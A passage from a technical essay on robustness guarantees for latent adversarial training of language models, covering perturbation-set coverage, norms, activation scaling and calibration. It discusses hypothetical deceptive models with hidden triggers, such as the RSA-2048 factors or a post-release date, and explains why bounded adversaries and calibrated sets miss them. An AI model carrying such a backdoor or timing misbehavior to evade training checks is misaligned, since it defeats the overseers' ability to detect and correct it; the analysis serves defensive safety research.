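The product on the right is the probability that an input both fits α and makes the model misbehave. It cannot exceed P(bad), and the approximation is exact when every bad input fits α, which is a version of the coverage condition. The description "any input at all" always meets that condition, but then the adversary has to estimate P(bad) directly, which was the original problem.

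An overseer also has to judge how the model would behave on an input that fits α, without producing such an input. Hubinger expected this judgement to depend heavily on tools for inspecting the model's internals. Latent adversarial training replaces it with an experiment in which the model runs with the edited activation.

### A trigger outside the radius

The standard hard case for all these methods uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number from a public factoring contest. It is the product of two primes that nobody has published. Hubinger borrows Christiano's example of a deceptive model that misbehaves only when its input contains these two factors. If someone publishes them after deployment, the model will probably encounter them eventually. Jermyn later used a more general version of this cryptographic example. Any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy works the same way.

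The comments on *Latent Adversarial Training* include the objection that a limit on the size of edits can keep the Surgeon from flipping the switch, and the coverage argument makes this precise. Suppose one hidden activation is 0 on ordinary prompts and 100 when the factors are present, and g misbehaves whenever that activation exceeds 50. A certificate for an L2 ball of radius 5 can be correct, because no change of length at most 5 takes the activation from 0 to 50. But D contains a change of length at least 100, so S does not contain D and the certificate does not apply to the prompt with the factors. Training against an adversary with that radius does not help, because the adversary never reaches the misbehavior and the loss never reflects it.

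Moving the cut to an earlier layer helps only if the layers in between amplify the change. A change of length 5 at the earlier layer can raise the activation to 50 only if those layers have a gain of at least 10 in some direction the adversary can find.

The other remedy is a larger radius, such as the weight-based cap in the reply to that comment. With weights and inputs of about 1 in size, d layers and N neurons per layer, an activation can't grow much beyond Nᵈ. This cap guarantees coverage because f cannot produce activations outside it. But for ten layers of 1,000 neurons, the cap is about 10³⁰, and no model will behave well under every change of that size.

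The reply also included a tighter cap, the product of each layer's largest eigenvalue in magnitude, but this cap doesn't always hold. The matrix [[0, 10], [0.1, 0]] from the discussion of μ has eigenvalues of magnitude 1 and can still make a vector ten times as long. The product of the largest singular values is a valid cap for a network of this simple kind, though it also grows quickly with depth.

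### Activations that no input produces

A set that is too large includes activations that no input produces. Some of these are easy to identify, such as activations with a negative entry when the layer ends by setting negative entries to zero. In a language model, almost every point is unreachable in the strict sense, because the number of prompts of a given length is finite and the activation space is continuous. But g will usually treat a point very close to a reachable activation much like the reachable one, so the points that cause trouble are those far from every reachable activation.

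Casper and colleagues welcome unreachable states as a way to expose unknown failures, but they also limited the perturbations. After each attack, they clipped the perturbed activations to the minimum and maximum of the unperturbed activations in the current batch, to reduce the risk of landing in "an irrelevant part of the latent space".

Clipping takes little compute, but it shows how hard it is to shrink S safely. The limits form a box that includes combinations of values that never occur together. If two neurons each range from 0 to 10 but are never both active, the point (10, 10) is inside the box and far from every reachable activation. The box can also exclude changes that matter. In the RSA-2048 example, no ordinary batch contains the value 100, so clipping would remove the one change the adversary needs to find.

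Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* that the problem is worse for language than for images. In vision, they say, most tiny changes to a hidden representation correspond to some tangible input, but in language the correspondence is sparse, which leaves a lot of "dead space", or regions of the hidden space that match no input. They average over the data distribution when they bound how sharply the loss can change between nearby representations, so dead space has probability zero and doesn't affect the bound.

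Rare inputs also nearly drop out of the average, since a prompt that makes up a billionth of the data contributes about a billionth of the total. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores untypical data points even when the model is unstable there. They defend this partly by arguing that some inputs have no right answer, such as a random ID string given to a model that judges whether a review is positive. That is reasonable for a sentiment classifier, but the untypical input is the one that matters when a model has a hidden trigger.

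A failure found in activation space therefore may not be reachable from any prompt. UK AISI's research agenda lists a related open problem called "eliciting bad contexts", the problem of determining whether an AI system contains enough information for someone to construct the contexts in which it might behave maliciously. A method for constructing these contexts would help separate the latent failures that real inputs can cause from those that only direct edits to activations can cause.

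### A ball and an ellipse

A network with two layers of two neurons each shows how much the shape of S matters. The first layer, f = diag(20, 1), multiplies the first number by 20 and leaves the second unchanged. The second layer is g = diag(0.25, 3). The inputs of concern are those within L2 distance 0.1 of x.

An input change (a, b) becomes (20a, b) at the hidden layer and (5a, 3b) at the output. If a² + b² is at most 0.01, the output change has length at most 0.5, which the input change (0.1, 0) produces.

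Now suppose someone works only at the hidden layer and uses a ball. The largest hidden change is (2, 0), so the ball needs a radius of 2 to cover every change the inputs of concern can cause. But that ball also contains (0, 2), which g turns into (0, 6), so the resulting bound is 6, twelve times the true worst case. The change (0, 2) would require the second input to move by 2, twenty times as far as the inputs of concern allow. If the model keeps its answer as long as the output moves by less than 1, it is safe on every input of concern, but a bound of 6 is too large to prove it.

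The inputs of concern actually cause hidden changes that form an ellipse with half-axes of 2 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second. The second layer maps this ellipse to one with half-axes of 0.5 and 0.3, which gives an exact bound of 0.5.

| Perturbation set at the hidden layer | Covers all the hidden changes? | Bound on the output change |
|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 0.1 | no | 0.3 |
| Ball of radius 1/6 | no | 0.5 |
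| Ball of radius 2 | yes | 6 |
| Ellipse with half-axes 2 and 0.1 | yes | 0.5 |

The ball of radius 1/6 gives the right number by coincidence. If training changed the second layer to diag(1, 3), this ball would still give 0.5, but the true worst case would be 2. A bound from a set that doesn't cover D is unreliable even if it looks plausible, and no ball in this example both covers D and gives a useful bound.

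The ellipse is a ball in different units, as in D-scaling. Dividing the first hidden number by 20 turns the ellipse back into a ball of radius 0.1. But finding those units required knowing f exactly, and anyone who knows f can multiply the two layers together and skip the hidden layer. In a deep network, f is nonlinear, and the region that corresponds to the ellipse is curved and changes shape with x. A more basic difficulty is that computing D requires a description of A, and people turned to latent perturbations largely because they couldn't describe the inputs they were worried about. The remaining option is to estimate the set from examples.

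### Fitting the set to data

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) makes a detailed attempt at this in robotics. It uses world models, which are networks that learn to predict what a robot's cameras will see after each action. An encoder compresses recent images into a latent state z, a vector that can have about 1,000 entries. A dynamics model takes z and an action and returns a probability distribution over the next latent state. The robot can then compare actions by their predicted results.

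In one task, a robot must slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same motion may serve the egg or flip it over, depending on friction that the cameras cannot detect. A robust robot should choose an action that works even in a bad case, and a control engineer would arrange this by bounding the friction. But friction is not an entry of z. Most changes to z correspond to nothing physical, and nobody knows which ones correspond to an oilier spatula.

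Seo and Bajcsy build their perturbation set out of two constraints. The first limits how far a perturbed prediction may depart from the model's own prediction, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. All predictions within a divergence of ε of the original form a KL ball. If the predictions are Gaussian with independent entries and the perturbation shifts only their means, the divergence is

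½ Σᵢ (shiftᵢ / σᵢ)²,

where σᵢ is the model's own uncertainty about entry i. The KL ball is then an ellipsoid that is wide where the model is uncertain and narrow where it is confident. With σ = (2, 0.1) and ε = 0.5, it is exactly the ellipse from the example above. The difference is that here the half-axes come from what the model learned about the variability of its data, and nobody has to derive them from f. (The full method also allows changes to the spread of the prediction.)

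The other constraint lets the perturbed prediction put only a small probability on unfamiliar states. A separate network, trained on latent states from the training data, scores how much each state differs from them, and states that score above a threshold count as unfamiliar. Seo and Bajcsy need this constraint because the dynamics model can assign high likelihood to states that no real scene produces, so the KL ball alone doesn't keep the adversary from using those states.

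### Calibrating the radius

The two constraints require a KL radius and a score threshold. Seo and Bajcsy choose both by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out examples to set a threshold with known coverage. For the radius, the score at each step measures the dynamics model's prediction error. It is the divergence between the distribution over the latent state that the encoder gives after seeing the next image and the one the dynamics model predicted beforehand.

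Steps within one run of the robot depend on each other, so the method treats each run as a single example and uses the largest score in that run. With n held-out runs and a permitted miss rate of α, the radius is the k-th smallest of the n scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. In one experiment n is 1,000 and α is 0.01, so the radius is the 991st smallest score.

The proof is by counting. Suppose the new run is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that all orderings of the 1,001 runs are equally probable. Then the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,001. It is no larger than the radius if its rank is 991 or lower, which has probability 991/1,001, or just over 99%. This holds for any distribution of scores and any model, good or bad, since a poor model gets a larger radius.

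The 99% is an average over possible calibration sets, and with few runs the coverage from a particular set can be noticeably lower. Seo and Bajcsy had 50 held-out runs on the real robot, so even setting the radius to the largest score guarantees an average coverage of only 50/51, about 98%. By their formula for the variation between independent calibration sets, about one set in twenty would give a radius with true coverage below 94%.

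For the familiarity threshold, the method guarantees only that the detector accepts familiar states at the chosen rate. The method has no examples of implausible states for calibration, so whether the detector rejects them depends on how well the scoring network learned.

### Experiments with cars, blocks and eggs

The clearest test uses a simulated toy car, because Seo and Bajcsy could compute the right answer for it. The car moves at constant speed and must avoid a circle, and the world model receives only images. A hidden disturbance randomly reverses the steering in one version and pushes the car sideways or along its path in another. A state is unsafe if the worst disturbance can force the car into the circle whatever the controller does. The table compares the full method with versions that use altered perturbation sets. A false alarm is a safe state that the method labels unsafe, and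 a miss is an unsafe state that it labels safe.

| Perturbation set | Reversed steering: false alarms | Reversed steering: misses | Pushes: false alarms | Pushes: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.7% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Half the KL radius | 1.1% | 13.6% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Twice the KL radius | 12.6% | 2.2% | 73.3% | 0.7% |
| No limit on unfamiliar states | 38.1% | 0.1% | 75.9% | 0.0% |
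| Euclidean ball, also calibrated | 79.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 25.0% |

The table shows both failures of coverage: some sets are too small and miss real dangers, while others are so large that they include dangers that don't exist. Seo and Bajcsy calibrated the radius of the Euclidean ball in the same way, but it was still far too large for one disturbance and too small for the other. Calibration can choose the size of a set, but no size works well if the shape is poor.

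The next experiment used a simulated arm that tilts one block to slide another off it onto a third, with random mass, friction and bounciness. A safety filter monitored the arm's usual controller and took over when the worst plausible future looked unsafe. With one controller, the filter cut failures from 54% to 19% and raised successes from 44% to 73%. Without the limit on unfamiliar states, the arm never succeeded, because the adversary could make the block fall in physically impossible ways and the filter predicted danger everywhere. The arm still failed 43% of the time despite the extra caution.

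On the real arm with the egg, they varied friction by leaving the spatula bare or covering it with one of two kinds of tape. The robust filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. In a separate test, the robot sampled eight candidate sequences of movements and chose the one with the best outcome under the calibrated disturbance. This raised the success rate from 35% to 70%, but with 20 trials for each method, the size of the improvement is quite uncertain. Choosing by the model's ordinary predictions gave no improvement over not choosing.

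Seo and Bajcsy also prove a result much like the coverage argument. If the perturbation set contains the real dynamics, the safety value computed against the worst case in the set never overestimates the true one. But their experiments only approximate the theorem's premises. They use another network to search for the worst disturbance by gradient ascent, with penalties instead of hard limits, so the search may miss the worst case or leave the set. Jermyn had suggested a similar penalty on the size of the Surgeon's edits. Seo and Bajcsy therefore have statistical evidence for coverage, but their evidence for robustness still comes from an attack.

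### Why calibration does not cover an adversary

One could adapt this method to a language model by collecting activation changes between many pairs of prompts, fitting an ellipsoid to them, and using held-out pairs to set its size. The resulting perturbation set would have, say, 99% coverage on new pairs from the same source. The ellipsoid would replace the KL ball, which doesn't carry over directly because Seo and Bajcsy say their formulation needs a model that outputs a probability distribution, and the activation f(x) is a single vector with no predicted spread.

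The guarantee depends mostly on that last condition. The counting argument needs the new example to be equally likely to take any rank, which isn't true of a prompt that someone chose because it does something unusual. Suppose a thousand held-out prompts fix the radius and none of them contains the factors of RSA-2048. A prompt that does contain them may produce a change twenty times larger than the radius. The 99% figure remains true because it describes prompts drawn as the first thousand were. One such prompt in a hundred can still fall outside the set, at any distance, and the guarantee doesn't limit what the model does there. An attacker who can search will look for a prompt outside the set and then use it every time.

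An average can also hide a weak spot when no attacker is involved. If 2% of a robot's runs take place on an unusual surface and the set misses half of those, overall coverage can still be 99%. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that their guarantee is this kind of average. They add that it may weaken further as the adversary steers predictions away from the calibration data, as it was built to do. The adversary also cannot produce an outcome that the world model never learned to represent, which is another reason the method cannot account for a trigger absent from all the data.

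Hubinger found the same limit with a simpler calculation. Suppose that a model behaved acceptably on m training steps and that training and deployment steps are independent draws from one distribution. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in n deployment steps is n/(m + n + 1). For a million training steps and 10,000 deployment steps, that is about 1%. But a deceptive model could use any difference between training and deployment to decide when to misbehave, and the date might be enough. Every prompt after release is dated later than the calibration data, so a model that misbehaves after a certain date could pass any number of calibration runs and then fail on every prompt after release.

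Calibrating on attacks helps to the extent that future attacks resemble past ones. A set fitted to a thousand known jailbreaks should cover most new prompts built by the same methods, so it is useful against people who copy those methods. It gives no assurance about a new method, whose prompts don't come from the same distribution as the first thousand. To cover an adversary who can choose any prompt within a stated limit, the bound has to be derived from f and that limit.

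## Measuring the size of an activation perturbation

Papers on latent adversarial training usually bound activation changes by a radius in the L2 norm, given as a plain number such as 2.0 or 6.0. But two networks can produce identical outputs on every input and still differ a hundredfold in how much a change of that length affects them. A guarantee therefore also has to specify what the radius is relative to.

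### What each norm allows

An activation in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the four models in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, has 4,096 entries. An L2 radius of 6 lets an adversary change every entry by about 0.094 (6/√4,096), or change one entry by 6 and leave the others as they are.

Other limits treat spread-out and concentrated perturbations differently. The table shows how far a perturbation within each limit can shift two kinds of feature, which are quantities that later layers compute from the activation. The concentrated feature is the value of a single entry. The spread feature is the sum of all 4,096 entries, divided by 64 so that both features correspond to directions of length 1.

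| Limit on the change | Most it can add to every entry at once | Largest shift in the concentrated feature | Largest shift in the spread feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ radius 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 6 |
| L2 radius 6 | 0.094 | 6 | 6 |
| L1 radius 6 | 0.0015 | 6 | 0.094 |
| At most 409 entries, each by at most 5 | cannot reach every entry | 5 | 32 |

The last row combines the two example limits in *Latent Adversarial Training*, which are changing at most 10% of the units and changing each by at most 5. Together they allow an L2 length of up to about 101.

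The L1 budget that a commenter proposed to Jermyn suits the cryptographic switch, where one neuron has to rise from 0 to above 50. An L1 radius just over 50 is enough to flip the switch, and an adversary who spreads that budget evenly adds only 0.012 to each entry. An L∞ limit would have to exceed 50 for every entry, which would allow a perturbation with an L2 length of 3,200. But the L1 budget is a poor choice if the switch is a direction spread over thousands of neurons. An L2 radius of 6 can shift any feature of length 1 by up to 6, whether the feature is a single neuron or spread over thousands.

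One can also choose a norm by looking at the changes that real noise causes. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) describes adversarial fine-tuning of BERT with perturbed word embeddings. Several kinds of text noise changed the embedding entries by small, similar amounts, which supported the choice of L∞. The radius of 10⁻⁴ was chosen by comparing results, because it reliably raised the loss while keeping the embeddings close to the originals.

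### One function, many radii

Some hidden units compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. Since max(0, 100z) equals 100 × max(0, z), multiplying such a unit's incoming weights and constant by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's output unchanged on every input.

Suppose the unit's activation is 3 and its outgoing weight is 2, so it contributes 6 to the next layer. Adding 1 to the activation raises the contribution to 8. After the rescaling, the activation is 300, the outgoing weight is 0.02 and the contribution is still 6, but adding 1 to the activation now raises the contribution only to 6.02. Rescaling every unit in the layer this way turns a correct certificate for radius 5 into a correct certificate for radius 500 without making the network any safer.

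The same problem affects the bound in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) for a detector of malicious instructions hidden in documents. The detector computes a score by projecting an activation onto a unit vector, and it raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold b. For a harmless input with score s, the smallest change to the activation that triggers an alarm has L2 length exactly b − s. If the activations and the threshold are all multiplied by ten, the detector flags the same inputs, but this "robustness radius" also grows tenfold.

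During training, a model can use this freedom to weaken perturbations of a fixed size. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, perturbed word embeddings within a fixed radius. The model could have made these perturbations insignificant by learning very long embeddings, so they first rescaled the embeddings to have mean 0 and variance 1, weighting each word by its frequency. They aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary text and did not present the method as a defence, because a perturbed embedding matches no word.

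### Layer normalisation and the growing residual stream

Most current transformers normalise the residual stream before each attention or MLP block reads it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) writes the update as

h(l) = h(l−1) + F(Norm(h(l−1))),

where F is the block's computation. A common choice of Norm is RMSNorm, which divides an activation by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain gᵢ:

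RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢhᵢ / √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d).

Doubling h also doubles the denominator, so the result stays the same. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) notes that Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all use RMSNorm, and takes this as a sign that direction matters more than length.

The rescaling trick therefore works on the whole stream. Multiplying the embeddings and everything the blocks write into the stream by 10 makes the stream ten times as long at every layer. Each block and the output layer still receive the same normalised input, so the model behaves as before, ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. But a perturbation of length 6 now has a tenth of its former effect. Layer normalisation doesn't prevent this, because the perturbation enters the stream before the next normalisation, whereas Miyato and colleagues perturbed after normalising.

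A model in training could therefore reduce its loss under a fixed radius by lengthening its activations. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, discourages this, as do short training runs, such as the 60 steps in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. Developers can check for lengthening by comparing the typical activation length before and after training.

One can also rotate the residual stream without affecting the output. To do this, one moves the RMSNorm gains into the weights that follow them, rotates every vector that enters the stream, and reverses the rotation in every matrix that reads from it. The rotation preserves an L2 ball but not an L∞ ball, because a change of 0.094 in each of 4,096 entries may become a change of 6 in a single entry.

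Even within one model, the effect of a fixed radius depends on the layer. In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) explain that the residual stream tends to get longer because each block adds to it. Even an update at a right angle to the stream lengthens it. For example, adding a perpendicular update of length 3 to a stream of length 4 gives a stream of length 5. Vu and Nguyen found roughly exponential growth across layers. If the stream grew by 5% per layer, it would be more than twice as long at layer 24 as at layer 8, so the same radius would be less than half as large relative to the activation.

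Differences between models can be much larger. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) moved activations along a direction related to the framing of moral questions. A change of length 60 in Qwen2.5-7B had similar effects to a change of length 2 in Llama-3.1-8B, and each was about 14% of the typical activation length at the layer where it was applied. At those layers, a radius of 6 is therefore about 1.4% of the typical activation length in Qwen and about 40% in Llama. Shi attributes the large Qwen figure partly to running the models in a compressed number format, so the percentages may differ for uncompressed models. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a similar contrast, with steering strengths of 8 to 14 in a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 in a Gemma model, and attributes it mainly to scale.

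Researchers often use one radius for several models. *Trusted Model Environment* used a radius of 2.0 for three models from different developers. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* chose its radius on Qwen3-8B and kept it for other model families. In its experiments, larger radii made attacks less successful, with little further gain above 1, but that threshold may differ for a model whose activations have larger or smaller norms.

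Some architectures limit how much the residual stream grows across layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists several methods, including one that multiplies each block's normalised input by 1/√(l+1) at layer l and another that normalises each block's output. Figliolia and Millidge store the stream's length separately and keep its direction on a sphere of fixed radius. In their tests, the streams of standard models were up to 120 times as long as those of their own models. Because the sphere's radius is fixed, a fixed perturbation radius would correspond to about the same angle at every layer.

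### Scaling each neuron by its own spread

Casper and colleagues noticed that neurons within a single layer can also have very different ranges, unlike the pixels of an image. One neuron may vary between 0 and 0.1 while its neighbour varies between 0 and 50. They therefore tried a normalised distance, which applies the limit ε to the perturbation and then multiplies each entry by that neuron's standard deviation in the current batch. This allows larger perturbations to neurons that vary more. A minimum allowance ensures that neurons that hardly vary can still be perturbed.

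Apart from this minimum, rescaling individual units does not affect the normalised distance. Multiplying a unit's activation by 100 also multiplies its standard deviation and the permitted change by 100.

Casper and colleagues found no clear difference between the normalised and the ordinary distance in experiments on image classification, text classification and text generation. This is only weak evidence that the choice of distance doesn't matter. They tried several radii with each distance and compared the best trade-offs between ordinary and robust performance, so a good choice of radius may have compensated for a poor choice of distance. They also measured resistance to particular attacks and trojans, whereas a certificate depends on which changes the set contains.

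However, the normalised distance, like clipping, works badly for the cryptographic switch, because a neuron that is 0 on every ordinary prompt gets only the minimum allowance.

### Relative size and angle

A simpler remedy in the residual stream is to state the radius as a fraction of the activation's length. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) recommends this for steering experiments, which add a chosen direction to a model's activations, because residual stream activations are longer in larger models. Casper and colleagues used a fixed proportion of the activation norm when they compared perturbations at different layers. Lengthening or rotating the whole stream doesn't affect a relative radius.

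However, rescaling a single unit does affect a limit set as a percentage of the activation's length. The activation (3, 4) has length 5, so a 10% limit allows a change of 0.5. If the first unit's activation becomes 100 times as large, the activation is (300, 4) and the limit rises to about 30. The adversary can then change the second unit by about 30 instead of 0.5, although the network computes the same function as before.

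Single entries of a transformer's residual stream, called massive activations, can also be far larger than the rest. They can dominate the vector's length, so a perturbation limited to 10% of that length can still overwrite all the other entries. A modest relative size doesn't ensure that the perturbed activation looks ordinary either. After Shi's 14% change in the Qwen model, about 6% of the entries lay more than three standard deviations from their usual mean, compared with the 0.3% expected under a normal distribution.

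A perturbation can also be limited by the angle through which it turns the activation. Turning an activation of length r through an angle θ, without changing its length, moves it a distance of 2r sin(θ/2). A rotation that moves an activation a distance of 6 therefore turns it by about 17 degrees if its length is 20, and by less than 2 degrees if its length is 200. Some steering methods rotate activations in this way.

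Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, examined whether an activation's length carries information of its own. They trained simple classifiers to recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the activations of seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Classifiers given only the direction did almost as well as those given the whole activation, while those given only the length did little better than guessing.

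But the length still affected how well the models wrote. When Aparin and Gaintseva turned activations strongly towards a concept, also making them 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and barely changed the strength of the concept in the output. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. They suggest that a longer activation has more room for other information. The architecture may also explain the result, because later blocks add updates whose size doesn't depend on the activation's length, so the same update changes the direction of a longer activation less.

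Coverage also requires allowing some change in length, because real inputs produce activations of different lengths. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports that, for question and answer pairs in eight models, the standard deviation of the length in the later layers was at most 8.5% of the mean in the four main models and at most 14.6% in any model. Aparin and Gaintseva found much more variation in most layers of a Gemma model. A perturbation set that allows only rotations would exclude most real differences between two prompts, even small ones. Allowing the lengths to differ up to a limited ratio solves this, though the resulting set still treats all directions alike.

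### Distances taken from data

A covariance-weighted distance also takes account of how neurons vary together. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on some set of inputs, the squared size of a change δ is

δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

Suppose two neurons each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The change (1, 1) has size 1.03, while (1, −1), which moves them in opposite directions, has size 4.47. Per-neuron scaling would give both changes a size of 1.41. All changes up to a given size form an ellipsoid, like Seo and Bajcsy's KL ball, but this ellipsoid is fitted to the variation between inputs.

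This distance is the same in any linear coordinates. If an invertible matrix A turns each activation h into Ah, then δ becomes Aδ and Σ becomes AΣAᵀ. The new squared size is

(Aδ)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Aδ) = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ,

because the factors of A cancel. Neither rescaling nor rotation can therefore make a weak guarantee look strong.

A drawback is that the guarantee depends on the data used to estimate Σ. A layer with 4,096 neurons has a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries, and Σ has no inverse unless the sample contains more than 4,096 activations. Perturbations in directions where the sample hardly varies count as very large, so a small ellipsoid leaves them out, even if one of those directions is a hidden trigger.

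Familiar edits to text can also serve as a unit. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) compares the certified radius of a small classifier with the L∞ distances between the embeddings of real words. The radius, 10⁻⁴, was far below the average distance between a word and the same word with one letter dropped, so the certificate didn't cover even a typical typo. Rescaling the embeddings doesn't affect this comparison, because the typo distances scale along with everything else. The paper calls the comparison a heuristic, not a formal guarantee.

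### Distance measured by the change in output

Measuring a perturbation by its effect on the output would avoid having to choose internal units. For example, the perturbation set S could contain every δ that changes the model's output distribution by a KL divergence of at most 0.1. Rescaling or rotating the hidden layer does not change S, because the outputs stay the same.

But then the claim that no δ in S changes the output much is true by definition, for dangerous and safe models alike. The coverage premise doesn't help, because showing that S contains the change caused by a prompt x′ requires showing that the model's output on x′ is close to its output on x, which is what the guarantee was supposed to establish.

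The distance and the guaranteed property have to measure different things, or the guarantee is circular. Miyato and colleagues limited the perturbation's length in the embedding space and used the KL divergence only as the quantity to keep small. One could also limit δ by its effect on ordinary tasks and then ask whether any permitted δ makes the model give dangerous instructions. That question is not circular, but a hidden trigger might also change behavior on ordinary tasks, and S would then exclude it.

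Another solution is to keep an internal radius and report the gain with it. *A framework for auditing grounding claims* (2025) does this for a linear map from a hidden state to an output, in a small network that follows commands in a grid world. The map's gain is 1.680, so a change of L2 length 0.5 can move the output by at most 0.84. If the hidden state became 100 times as large, the gain would fall to 0.0168, and a radius of 50 would give the same limit. The radius and the gain mean little separately, but their product doesn't depend on the scale. For a nonlinear network, the gain at a single point gives only an approximation, so a proof also has to bound its error.

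The same example shows that random perturbations are a poor guide to what a radius means. Across 256 random changes of length 0.5, the output moved by 0.095 on average, about a ninth of the worst case. The gap can be much wider in a large model. If an activation has 4,096 entries, a random change of length 6 typically moves it by only about 0.094 along a given unit-length feature direction, while an adversary can move it by 6.

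The table shows which ways of measuring size keep their meaning when someone rewrites a network without changing what it computes.

| How the limit measures size | Rescaling single ReLU units | Lengthening the whole residual stream | Rotating the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed L1 or L∞ radius | changes | changes | changes |
| Fixed L2 radius | changes | changes | keeps |
| Number of changed units | keeps | keeps | changes |
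| Standard deviations of each neuron | keeps | keeps | changes |
| Fraction of the activation's L2 length | changes | keeps | keeps |
| Angle | changes | keeps | keeps |
| Covariance-weighted distance | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Change in output | keeps | keeps | keeps |

Which columns matter depends on the location. Rescaling a single entry of the residual stream changes the function, because RMSNorm combines all the entries in its denominator, so relative size and angle are reasonable units there. In a hidden layer of ReLU units, rotation would change the function because each unit sets its own negative values to zero, and per-neuron scaling is enough.

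### Rankings that depend on the metric

Even measures that none of these rewritings change can differ on which of two perturbations is larger. In *How Perturbations Propagate* (September 2026), Chan, Liu and colleagues applied six kinds of text corruption to Wikipedia passages and measured the effects in four GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models. They used two measures of output, the share of the generated text that changed and the model's average prediction loss, which was 3.92 on clean text. The table gives their results for GPT-2 with 30% corruption.

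| Corruption | Share of generated text changed | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.02 |

Random characters are the most disruptive corruption when measured by changed text, but random tokens are the most disruptive when measured by prediction loss. The order of synonyms and shuffling also reverses between the two measures. A limit of 7.5 on prediction loss would allow random characters and exclude random tokens, while a limit of 0.6 on changed text would do the opposite.

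Chan and colleagues also compared the hidden activations, using a similarity score that ignores rotation and overall scale. By this score, random characters and typos changed the activations most, and shuffling changed them relatively little. However, four of the corruptions change how the text splits into tokens, so part of the measured difference comes from comparing positions that no longer match. Chan and colleagues also estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy locally, and random tokens increased this number the most.

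The measures did agree in a more controlled comparison. Chan and colleagues replaced tokens in GPT-2's input either with ones chosen by a gradient-based attack or with random ones at the same positions. At 30% corruption, the attack did more damage by both output measures and changed the hidden activations more by both internal measures. The study perturbed text rather than activations, and its models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how far the rankings would diverge for latent attacks on larger models.

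## Restricting the directions of a perturbation

A radius limits how far an activation may move but not in which direction, and two changes of the same length can have very different effects. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, measured this difference in the 64-layer model Qwen3-32B. They used 72 rewordings of multiple-choice questions, where the model answered the original correctly and the reworded version wrongly. For each pair, they subtracted the reworded question's activation from the original's, at the last token of the prompt after layer 54, to get a correction vector. They added half of this vector and let the model finish. As controls, they added random vectors of the same length, some at right angles to the correction.

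| Change added at layer 54 | Wrong answers corrected | Average rise in the correct answer's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the vector back to the original | 51.4% | 2.153 |
| Random vector of equal length | 2.78% | 0.013 |
| Random vector of equal length, at right angles | 1.56% | −0.005 |

This test repairs errors, but an adversary wants to cause them. Hu and colleagues tested that separately by taking rewordings that the model answered correctly and moving each one's activation 50% farther from the original. The model then failed on 9.63% of them.

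### Why random changes do so little

A random change has only a tiny component along any one direction, and most of it lies in directions that have almost no effect on the output. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the entries of the activation, and its null space contains the directions in which a very small change has no effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86% to 94% of a random perturbation, measured by squared length, lies in this null space. The remaining part of a perturbation of length 6 therefore still has a length of about 1.5 to 2.2. But this part also points in a random direction, and its effects on the output are too scattered to push the model towards any one behavior.

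Changes along the activation itself, which only lengthen or shorten it, do little harm either. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) perturbed every token at layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, where activations are typically 15 to 25 long. A perturbation of length 1 that turned the activation raised the prediction loss by 0.368, 42.9 times as much as one of the same length that lengthened or shortened it. This is what one would expect from layer normalisation.

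The effect of a change depends on more than its size and the gain of the layers it passes through. Suppose the change (1, 0) enters a few layers and leaves as (1, 1) for one prompt and as (1, −1) for another. Both results have length √2, so the gain is the same. If the second number is the change in the correct answer's margin, the margin rises by 1 for the first prompt and falls by 1 for the second. Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this. A certificate based only on gain must allow for the harmful case on every prompt, which makes it safe but pessimistic.

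### Six perturbation structures

A perturbation set can allow some directions and exclude others, as structured uncertainty in robust control excludes errors that cannot occur. The table lists six candidates, where h is the activation and d is the number of entries in h.

| Structure | Permitted changes | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | only the size is limited |
| A few units | at most k entries of δ are nonzero | the changes that matter happen in a few neurons |
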